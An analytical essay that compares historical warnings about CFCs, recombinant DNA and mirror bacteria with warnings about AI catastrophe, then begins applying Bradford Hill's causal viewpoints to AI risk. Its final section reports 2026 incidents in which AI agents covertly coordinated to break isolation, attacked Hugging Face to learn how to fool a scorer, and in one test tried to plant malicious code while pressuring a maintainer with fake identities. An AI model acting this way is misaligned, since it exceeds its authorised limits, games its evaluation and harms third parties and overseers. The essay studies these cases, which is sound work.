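The scientist James Lovelock had found one of the gases, CFC-11, in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. As Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, the atmosphere seemed to contain roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. Rowland wanted to know what would eventually happen to it, and he and Molina worked out an answer in four steps:

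1. CFCs persist in the lower atmosphere. Sunlight, rain or oxidation removes most gases, but CFCs don't absorb the sunlight that gets that far down, hardly dissolve in water, and lack the carbon-hydrogen bonds that oxidation usually attacks.
2. Over decades they drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone.
3. Ultraviolet light of very short wavelength, which oxygen and ozone block lower down, breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms.
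4. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions.

In the cycle, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone without being used up. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

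Laboratory measurements supported the chemistry. Chemists had measured which wavelengths CFCs absorb and how fast chlorine reacts with ozone and the other main gases in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland had to infer how CFCs would behave in the real atmosphere. They calculated the upward drift with a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column, and got lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. They couldn't rule out an unknown process that removed CFCs lower down. Scientists also knew almost nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere, so the calculations covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland pointed out this gap, which later turned out to be the important one.

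The evidence was "scanty" at first, as Physics Today put it in 1995, but the argument made predictions that people could check quickly. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect stratospheric air and found that CFC-11 became scarcer with height, as Molina and Rowland had calculated. Other researchers then found chlorine monoxide. A hidden removal process would have kept CFC-11 from building up, but its concentration in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979. The first good test of the CFC argument took about a year, whereas climate modellers had to wait decades to check their temperature projections. However, the balloon measurements tested only the early steps of the argument, not how much ozone would disappear.

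### How the estimates of ozone loss moved

The US government relied on the National Academy of Sciences to assess the danger. The Academy's successive reports estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at roughly the same rate:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, with a best estimate of about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
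| 1984 | 2–4% |

The best estimate of ozone depletion more than doubled in three years and then fell by about four-fifths over the next five. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the 1982 report, Ralph Cicerone gave his own view that new laboratory measurements caused most of these changes. Chemists kept revising their figures for the speed of reactions that free chlorine or lock it up, and they added compounds that earlier models had left out. Several of these were so hard to measure that nobody had yet detected them in the atmosphere. Cicerone said he wouldn't be surprised if the estimates kept going up and down.

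The stated ranges weren't wide enough either. Around the time of the Academy's 1979 report, NASA gave a 95% probability that the ozone loss would be between 7.5% and 29.8% (European Commission, 1980). By 1984 the Academy's whole range lay below NASA's. NASA had allowed for errors in the known reaction rates, but such a calculation can't include reactions that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues made the same point about the Large Hadron Collider.

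According to Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, a British government report held that estimates of ozone depletion were of doubtful significance. In *The Hole Story* (1992), the libertarian magazine Reason complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly", adding that by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences thought total ozone might even increase.

These critics were right about the numbers, but the mechanism was much less uncertain. Cicerone had no serious doubt that chlorine was attacking ozone about 40 kilometres up. He was unsure about the total change because a loss at that height might lead to extra ozone below 25 kilometres, which could cancel much of the loss. So someone in 1982 could be nearly certain that CFCs destroyed ozone without knowing whether the ozone layer as a whole would become much thinner.

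Even a small loss of ozone could do a lot of harm. The Academy's 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If the harm rises in proportion, a 2% loss would mean at least 24,000 cases, and a 16.5% loss at least 198,000. The revisions affected how much a government should have been willing to spend on prevention, but they didn't show that the risk was negligible. If an increase in total ozone was a real possibility, the case for an expensive ban was weaker in 1984 than in 1979.

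### The order of evidence and regulation

Governments acted several times, with different evidence each time:

| Date | Evidence | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their argument | |
| 1975 | Balloons confirm that CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up there | |
| September 1976 | The Academy estimates an eventual loss of about 7% | |
| March 1978 | | Three US agencies order an end to CFC propellants in most spray cans |
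| 1979–1984 | The Academy's estimate rises to 16.5%, then falls to 2–4% | |
| March 1985 | | The Vienna Convention commits countries to research but doesn't limit CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| 1986 | Instruments on the ground in Antarctica detect high levels of chlorine monoxide | |
| 23 August 1987 | A research aircraft finds high chlorine monoxide over Antarctica but little change in ozone | |
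| 16 September 1987 | The aircraft finds about two-thirds of the ozone gone | The Montreal Protocol schedules a 50% cut in CFC production |
| 1990 | | Countries agree in London to end production by 2000 |
| 1992 | | Countries agree in Copenhagen that industrial countries will stop by 1996 |

The 1978 ban is the clearest example of a government acting on a mechanism alone. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted a petition from an environmental group and told its staff to prepare a ban, citing the risk of injury from the destruction of ozone. No one could point to an injury, but the theory didn't predict visible damage by then. The Academy's 1976 report expected ozone to fall by only about 0.1% a year at first, according to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, and Cicerone thought that aircraft pollution could have added enough ozone at lower altitudes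 to mask a 1.5% loss. The absence of observed damage was therefore hardly evidence against the theory.

The ban was also fairly cheap. It covered "non-essential" sprays such as deodorants, and many manufacturers had already changed propellants or switched to pumps. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The EPA was still considering whether to restrict CFCs in refrigerators, according to Chemical & Engineering News's *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*. Only Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar controls on sprays in the late 1970s, and world production of CFCs was soon growing again.

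Governments knew about the ozone hole when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, but scientists hadn't yet settled its cause. According to Joe Farman's *Unfinished business of ozone protection* (2007), the negotiators reached agreement on 16 September 1987. The flight that provided some of the best evidence against CFCs took place that same day, so its results can't have influenced the text. These dates don't fit the conventional story, described in Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, and governments responded.

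Governments agreed to end CFC production altogether only after the evidence had improved. Rowland says a complete phaseout became a widely accepted goal once scientists had attributed the ozone hole to man-made chlorine and found smaller ozone losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Each time governments tightened the rules, they did so after the evidence had grown stronger, though this doesn't prove that the evidence was their only reason.

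### The hole that nobody predicted

Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. Average ozone there in October, during the Antarctic spring, fell by more than a third between the 1960s and 1984. No model had predicted such a loss, and the team at first suspected its instruments. Satellite data soon showed that the loss extended across the whole south polar region.

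The 1974 cycle couldn't explain the hole. It needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful around 40 kilometres up but scarce in the lower stratosphere, where most of the Antarctic loss occurred. Researchers eventually found a different route:

1. In winter, strong winds isolate the air over Antarctica, and it cools to about −80°C, which is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere.
2. Chlorine that had been locked up in harmless compounds reacts on the cloud particles and turns into forms that sunlight can easily split.
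3. The clouds also trap nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again.
4. When the sun returns in spring, it frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide molecules then react with each other, and sunlight splits the product and frees the chlorine again, with no need for free oxygen atoms.

These were the reactions on particles that Molina and Rowland had said nobody understood. The chlorine came from CFCs, as they had warned, but it destroyed ozone much faster than expected, at a height and in a place where the models hadn't predicted such a loss.

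Scientists also considered two kinds of natural explanation, a change in the movement of Antarctic air and a change in its natural chemistry. Some suggested that unusually cold springs had caused the loss, but researchers found that the cooling came after the ozone had gone. Measurements from the 1987 flights were harder to explain by natural causes. On 23 August, only a few days after the sun had returned, chlorine monoxide was already abundant but ozone was nearly normal. By 16 September most of the ozone had disappeared, and as the aircraft crossed the ragged edge of the polar air, ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose. A shift in air currents wouldn't explain why the loss began only after sunlight returned, or why it matched the chlorine monoxide so closely, although it could have brought in air with less ozone.

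Some damage had probably begun much earlier. In 1985, statistical analyses still appeared to show no significant loss in the northern hemisphere. Rowland and his colleague Neil Harris re-examined 56 years of measurements from Arosa in Switzerland, treating each month separately because ozone varies much more in winter than in summer. They found less ozone after 1970 than before in several autumn and winter months. An international panel then checked northern stations with at least 22 years of data, and all 18 recorded less winter ozone in 1976–1986 than in the previous 11 years. So ozone may already have been declining over places where millions of people lived by the time of the 1978 ban.

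*Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, uses the ozone hole to illustrate the difference between uncertainty and ignorance. The Academy's scientists were uncertain about the speed of the reactions they knew about, and ignorant of the ones on polar clouds. In 1981 Cicerone complained that research had focused on total ozone and neglected how losses might vary with latitude and height, but he didn't predict the hole either.

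Even a well-tested mechanism may leave the size of the harm very uncertain in both directions. Some of the reactions that chemists added or corrected between 1979 and 1984 made the ozone forecast less alarming. The ozone hole is famous because it was a bad surprise, but the ozone case as a whole doesn't support the conclusion that unknown effects generally make a danger worse. Farman wrote in 1990, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, that an end to the problem might be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

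### CFCs as a precedent for AI

People who want early action on AI can point out that the 1978 ban would have failed the climate standard. Scientists hadn't measured any harm, and the Academy estimated the eventual ozone loss at anywhere from 2% to 20%. Waiting for the ozone hole before acting would have been a mistake, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. But CFCs were already in use, scientists could measure how much was in the air, and chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory. A claim about an unbuilt technology may lack these advantages.

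Engineers can sometimes calculate a machine's emissions from its design before it is built. Ozone researchers did this before they turned to CFCs. In the early 1970s they worried that planned fleets of supersonic aircraft would release nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in a cycle similar to chlorine's. Cicerone and Richard Stolarski worked out the chlorine cycle in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981.

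In August 1972 a natural event tested the nitrogen theory. A burst of protons from the sun produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and satellite instruments recorded a fall in ozone that lasted for weeks. By 1981 researchers could reproduce most of that fall in their calculations. This was evidence about the effect of a fleet that nobody had built, and it was possible because the planned aircraft would have released a familiar substance into the existing atmosphere.

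Whether an unbuilt technology can meet the laboratory condition depends on whether "unbuilt" means not yet made or only not yet released. A chemist with a few grams of CFC-11 could have measured its absorption of ultraviolet light before anyone sold a spray can. A warning issued then would have lacked Lovelock's measurements and the balloon samples, but its chemistry would have been just as good. Developers can likewise test an AI system that they have trained but not released, though not one that nobody knows how to build.

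Laboratory tests have limits even when the thing being tested already exists. Chlorine atoms are the same everywhere, but chemists failed to predict the ozone hole because they hadn't studied chlorine reactions on the surface of polar clouds. An AI developer has a similar problem if a system behaves well in every test and then encounters conditions that nobody thought to test.

An argument about an unbuilt technology can, however, include predictions that people can check along the way, as Molina and Rowland's did. Someone who expects capable AI systems to seek power could predict how often systems trained in a certain way will try to get round restrictions, and how that rate will change as they become more capable. If the predictions failed, the argument would lose support, as the CFC theory would have if the balloon samples had contained no CFCs. Successful predictions would support the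 early steps of the argument without showing that the final one, permanent human disempowerment, would follow.

The United States didn't need an exact forecast in 1978, partly because its first measure was modest. If the theory had turned out to be wrong, companies could have gone back to the old propellants. Hammitt (2009) recounts in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that national bans on CFCs in spray cans proved inadequate. There was no real limit on worldwide production until the Montreal Protocol. The CFC case is a good precedent for cheap and reversible precautions against a harm with a well-tested mechanism. It is a weaker precedent for halting a whole technology on the same evidence, because no government halted CFCs until scientists had measured the damage and identified its cause.

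## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: risks of organisms not yet made

In July 1974, a month after Molina and Rowland published their argument about CFCs, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with genes. CFCs were already in the air, but most of the organisms that worried the biologists did not exist. Fifty years later, another group warned against ever making mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. These two warnings are closer to the AI catastrophe claim than the warnings about cigarettes and CFCs are, because they mostly concerned organisms that nobody had made.

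### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might give people cancer, he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

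There was already some evidence about SV40 in people, because the virus had contaminated polio vaccine in the 1950s. At a conference in January 1973, experts heard that the several million people who had received the vaccine showed no sign of unusual cancer rates. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the man who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the dispute, adds that the experts found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. This was reassuring about the virus itself, but nobody had been exposed to a gut bacterium that carried its DNA.

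By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. After Boyer described the technique at a conference, the participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment:

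1. Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when bacteria of that kind didn't already have it.
2. Linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The committee argued that new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects, because *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and had few experimental data. They gave no probability and no model. Their warning would have failed the climate standard completely, yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

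### Containment in proportion to the risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later pointed out that nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them, which meant taking at least a small risk.

Expertise in making the new organisms didn't make the participants experts in disease. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled germs that could cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague had evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to think this through.

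They also disagreed about how cautious to be. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict categories of experiment, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with four or five against. Watson and Cohen both voted against it, Cohen because he hadn't seen the final wording.

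The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), says that most of the work should go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk. Estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so precautions should start strict and change as scientists learned more. Berg and his colleagues still wanted to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. They thought many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than people feared.

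The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in July 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. There were also three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that would do badly outside the laboratory. At the middle level, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of 10 millilitres would leave:

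10,000,000,000 bacteria × 1/100,000,000 = 100 survivors

A spill of 10 litres would leave about 100,000 surviving bacteria. This helps explain why the Asilomar statement also deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Containment made an escape less likely to matter but couldn't rule one out.

In staged testing, researchers begin with weak organisms behind strong barriers and relax the barriers if the results are not alarming. This works only if a small experiment is informative about a larger one and an accident at any stage would be survivable.

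### What the tests found and how the rules changed

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. NIH researchers put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether they would catch the virus. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so a negative result was stronger evidence than it would have been with most viruses. The experiment also tested one step in the 1974 argument, that a gut bacterium could deliver a virus's genes to the animal it lived in.

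The results appeared in *Science* in 1979 and were mostly reassuring. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some of the other material the team tested, which had two copies joined end to end, did cause infections, but much less readily than the virus itself. Handling the recombinant material therefore carried some risk, but seemed safer than handling ordinary polyoma.

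The historian Susan Wright thinks the scientists let politics influence the tests. In a meeting transcript quoted by Grist, one participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that some animals got tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. That last claim is overstated, since the team reported infections in *Science*, but the transcript supports her complaint about the design. A test with a weakened strain and one virus is good evidence about those two, but much weaker evidence about a hardy germ with a toxin gene.

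The NIH first loosened the rules in a major revision in December 1978, before the polyoma papers were published. Officials may have known the results by then, but they also had other evidence. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that K-12 could not easily become a dangerous epidemic germ. Biologists were also learning that bacteria can't express most animal genes the way animal cells do, which made accidental production of harmful animal proteins less likely. The NIH kept revising the guidelines every few months, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

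### Whether the caution was a mistake

By the start of 1979, Maxine Singer worried that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. Some of Asilomar's organisers later supported making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the committee that oversaw them. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them.

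In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the oversight committee, defends the early caution. He accepts that recombinant DNA turned out not to pose unique dangers, but says nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He adds that the rules probably delayed research by two or three years at most. He is more critical of the 1976 guidelines, which allowed for amendments but had no clear procedure for making them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

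That verdict seems fair. Scientists had little evidence in 1974, and a short pause did little harm compared with an epidemic. The strict rules were harder to justify by 1978. The absence of a disaster during the years of strict containment is weak evidence that the affair was a false alarm, although people who call it one usually cite the lack of any disaster. Nothing would have happened in those years if the organisms were harmless or if the barriers worked. The good record after the rules were loosened is much stronger evidence that the original fear was exaggerated, though it doesn't show that anyone should have known this in advance.

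Pollack and Cobb credit the debate with safety measures that made the technology usable. Berg has argued that caution also won the public's trust, but this is doubtful, at least for the first few years. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and attempts to ban the research in court, all after Asilomar. The scientists had said publicly that the work might be dangerous, and many people believed them.

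### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

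*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues in December 2024, warned that a mirror bacterium could kill people, animals and plants on a very large scale, and that nobody should make one. A technical report of about 300 pages gave the detailed argument. The paper had 38 authors from nine countries, according to JCVI, the research institute that one of them, Craig Venter, founded. They included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists. Two were Nobel laureates and 16 belonged to national academies, two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health. They thought that a mirror bacterium might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

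Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so the argument has to join findings about ordinary life:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror bacterium could live and grow | Its chemistry would work just as well in reverse, and many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness | How well it would compete for food in the wild |
| Immune systems would respond to it poorly | Immune cells recognise microbes largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies | How an animal would respond to a whole living cell. Scientists also know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates |
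| It could infect many species | Bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them | How fast it would multiply inside the body, and how often it would kill |
| It could spread through the environment | The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect it | Whether other predators, and the antibiotics that rival microbes make, would still stop it |

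Adamala and colleagues say that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences. The researchers "cannot rule out" deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, but they don't give a probability. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, as IFLScience reported in *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

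The four claims depend on one another. The same fact about handedness supports the claims about immune systems, viruses and predators, so if one of these is right, the others are more likely to be right too. If each of the four had an even chance of being right, this dependence would raise the probability of the whole argument above the 6% or so that independent claims would give it. But it also means that immunology and ecology don't provide two fully independent lines of evidence, because a mistake about how much handedness matters to living things would weaken both.

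### Objections and responses

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because much of the food in nature comes from living things and has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues concede this disadvantage, but reply that nutrients without handedness are common enough, even inside animals, and that an organism with few enemies can survive even if it grows slowly. Their warning in *Science* doesn't include the numbers needed to tell whether a mirror bacterium could survive growing that slowly.

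Another reason for doubt is that the immune experiments used separate molecules, while an infection involves whole cells. Some defences also don't depend on handedness. Mirror bacteria would still be exposed to stomach acid, and damaged tissue would still release its ordinary alarm signals. These defences might slow an infection, but relying on them would be risky, because people who lack just one part of the immune system can die of common infections.

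The signatories would forbid only work aimed at making mirror organisms and some of the key steps towards it. They would leave most work on synthetic cells free, as well as research on mirror molecules, which could make good drugs because they resist breakdown in the body. These exemptions matter to others who may worry that a ban would hold up useful medicine. The signatories can find few benefits that would require a living mirror bacterium, which makes their proposal much easier to accept than a halt to AI, from which companies and governments expect enormous benefits.

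The institutional response has been slow. The scientists who issued the warning planned meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, and they asked funders to declare that they would not support attempts to create mirror bacteria. More than a year and a half after the warning, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, found that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses". In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine reported secondhand, in *Дзеркальне життя* ("Mirror life"), that US government documents on dangerous biological research now mentioned mirror organisms and that the White House might be preparing restrictions.

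The research organisation RAND, where Parker and colleagues published their work, has also proposed a strategy that includes cooperation with China to prevent mirror life. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Mirror Life*, the strategy starts from the scientists' assessment of the danger. RAND's support therefore shows that policy analysts take the warning seriously, but adds little evidence that it is correct.

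### Why Asilomar's method would not work here

Researchers can test parts of the mirror bacteria argument safely. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. If animals had strong defences against these molecules, the argument would be much weaker, and the group says it would welcome such evidence.

The last stage would be a living mirror bacterium, which is the hazard itself. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) says that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear "does not apply". A scientist could test the bacterium in a sealed laboratory, and the first cell would probably not escape immediately, but accidents happen even at the highest levels of containment. Scientists could also make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might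 defeat that safeguard. Once someone had shown how to make a contained version, others could make one without the safeguards.

All of this was also true of recombinant *E. coli*. But an escaped *E. coli* cell with an extra gene would still have faced the immune systems, viruses, predators and antibiotics that keep ordinary *E. coli* in check, so a mistake in 1976 would probably have done limited harm. If the argument about mirror bacteria is right, those checks would mostly be missing, and nobody could distribute new countermeasures through the world's forests and oceans fast enough. Staged testing is a good way to investigate a danger only if people can recover from being wrong about it, and the damage from mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

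For now, AI developers can test in stages, studying a weak system in a restricted environment before building a stronger one, and a bad result usually does little harm. But the results may not carry over to stronger versions, as with the weakened bacteria in the polyoma tests. The restricted environment can also fail, as it did when AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face in 2026. For systems that could plan around their tests and resist correction, the last stage might be as dangerous as a living mirror bacterium, though that depends on the claim in dispute.

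### Agreement without observation

Thirty-eight scientists could agree about an organism that nobody had seen partly because they didn't need a new theory. Biologists had established over decades that enzymes and immune receptors depend on the shapes of molecules. The synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained the principle in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*: "My left glove won't fit my right hand." Basic chemistry also predicts that a mirror cell on its own would work exactly like the ordinary cell it copied. So scientists know a lot about a mirror bacterium before anyone makes it, and most of the uncertainty is about how it would interact with other organisms.

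Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria eventually. Their warning is more persuasive than one from long-standing opponents would be, because those who wanted to make the bacteria had a reason to look for flaws in the argument against it.

Still, the 38 signatories worked together, and people who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 38 independent judgments would be. Nobody has measured what immunologists or ecologists in general think, so calling this a consensus like the one on climate change would be an exaggeration. The signatories could also agree on what to do more easily than AI researchers could, because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and hardly anyone's job depended on them.

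The AI catastrophe claim has some solid results behind it, but no equivalent body of settled theory. A system that pursues an imperfect measure of what people want can do badly by their real standards, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did. Researchers can also predict fairly well how a language model's accuracy at predicting text improves with more data and computing power. But no accepted theory lets them predict a system's goals from a description of its training, the way chemistry lets them predict that a mirror protein won't fit an ordinary receptor. The best candidate for such a theory is the argument about power-seeking, which is disputed.

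AI also has no equivalent of mirror symmetry. A mirror *E. coli* would have the same abilities as an ordinary one, which scientists have studied for a century, but a superintelligence would differ from present systems in the abilities the argument is about. The mirror bacteria case is therefore strong evidence that a warning about an unbuilt technology can be well supported. It is much less useful for defending a particular probability of AI catastrophe, because the warning about mirror bacteria is supported by theory that AI researchers don't have.

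### Which warnings people remember

Arguments from past warnings are subject to selection bias. People remember the warnings about smoking and the ozone layer because they were right, and they forget most warnings that came to nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts issued 200 warnings about new technologies and 10 of them, or 5%, were right. If people later remembered 8 of the correct warnings and 19 of the 190 mistaken ones, about 30% of the warnings they remembered would be correct, so the warnings would seem six times as reliable as they were. A critic who collects false alarms creates the opposite bias. People can cite recombinant DNA in support of either view, as an example of wise precaution or of needless fear.

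Warnings that prevent the harm they predict, as in Nielsen's paradox, are also hard to score. If everyone agrees never to make mirror bacteria, a historian in 2100 could, with no new evidence, call the warning either a false alarm or a success.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists hadn't settled the question, or governments had never acted on the warning. This is evidence against the idea that regulators constantly panic over nothing. But it doesn't show how often warnings are right, because the sample contained only supposed false alarms, and a different panel might have classified some cases differently.

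Better evidence exists about predictions of which technologies will arrive. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote the list in advance, so nobody could choose the successes afterwards. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of experts score the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the forecasts were both correct and on time, but that about 80% of those on computing and communications were. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in those fields, such as the falling cost of computing.

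This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI capabilities by extending computing trends, but much less relevant to forecasts of catastrophe. Kahn and Wiener predicted which inventions would exist, and someone could have been right about every computer on their list without foreseeing any of the harm computers would cause.

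## AI risk in 2026 judged by Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

In July 2026 AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. People who argue about AI now have evidence besides forecasts, but it is hard to say how much the break-ins prove. Epidemiologists often face the same difficulty when an illness seems to be linked to something in people's surroundings. Many start from the nine viewpoints that Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking with Richard Doll, listed in a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine in January 1965.

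In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) asked when doctors may conclude that an observed association is causal. He offered nine viewpoints: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence", and said that no viewpoint could settle the question and none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether another explanation fits the facts equally well or better.

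The lecture became famous as a checklist anyway, an irony that *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out. *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (2025) objects to scoring the viewpoints and adding up the scores, because no algorithm can deliver a causal conclusion. It says a causal explanation becomes credible gradually, as rival explanations such as chance and bias fail to account for the association. Hill also started from an association that was already "perfectly clear-cut" and not plausibly due to chance. *The Bradford Hill Criteria* (2013) complains that courts and scientific authors often skip the step of establishing such an association, a step that matters a great deal for AI.

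### Two claims, and what happened in July

Hill's viewpoints give very different results for the AI catastrophe claim and for the claim that current AI agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody authorised (the incident claim). People often treat these two claims as one.

The best evidence for the incident claim is the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They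 seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also had an incident. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with seven models, an agent acted against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

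According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave these agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do, so the agents hadn't escaped. Its investigation found no real harm, which makes the AISI runs mainly evidence of attempts, whereas the agents at Hugging Face succeeded.

One well-documented case is enough to establish the incident claim, which is only that such incidents sometimes happen. Hill's viewpoints are more useful for explaining why they happen and judging whether the explanation is likely to apply to other systems.

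### Strength, consistency and specificity

Strength is the size of the association. Hill's example was the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses that got filthy water from one company and 5 per 10,000 houses that got cleaner water from its rival. Deaths were uncommon even in the houses with filthy water, but they were 14 times as common there as in the other houses, and that ratio pointed to the water.

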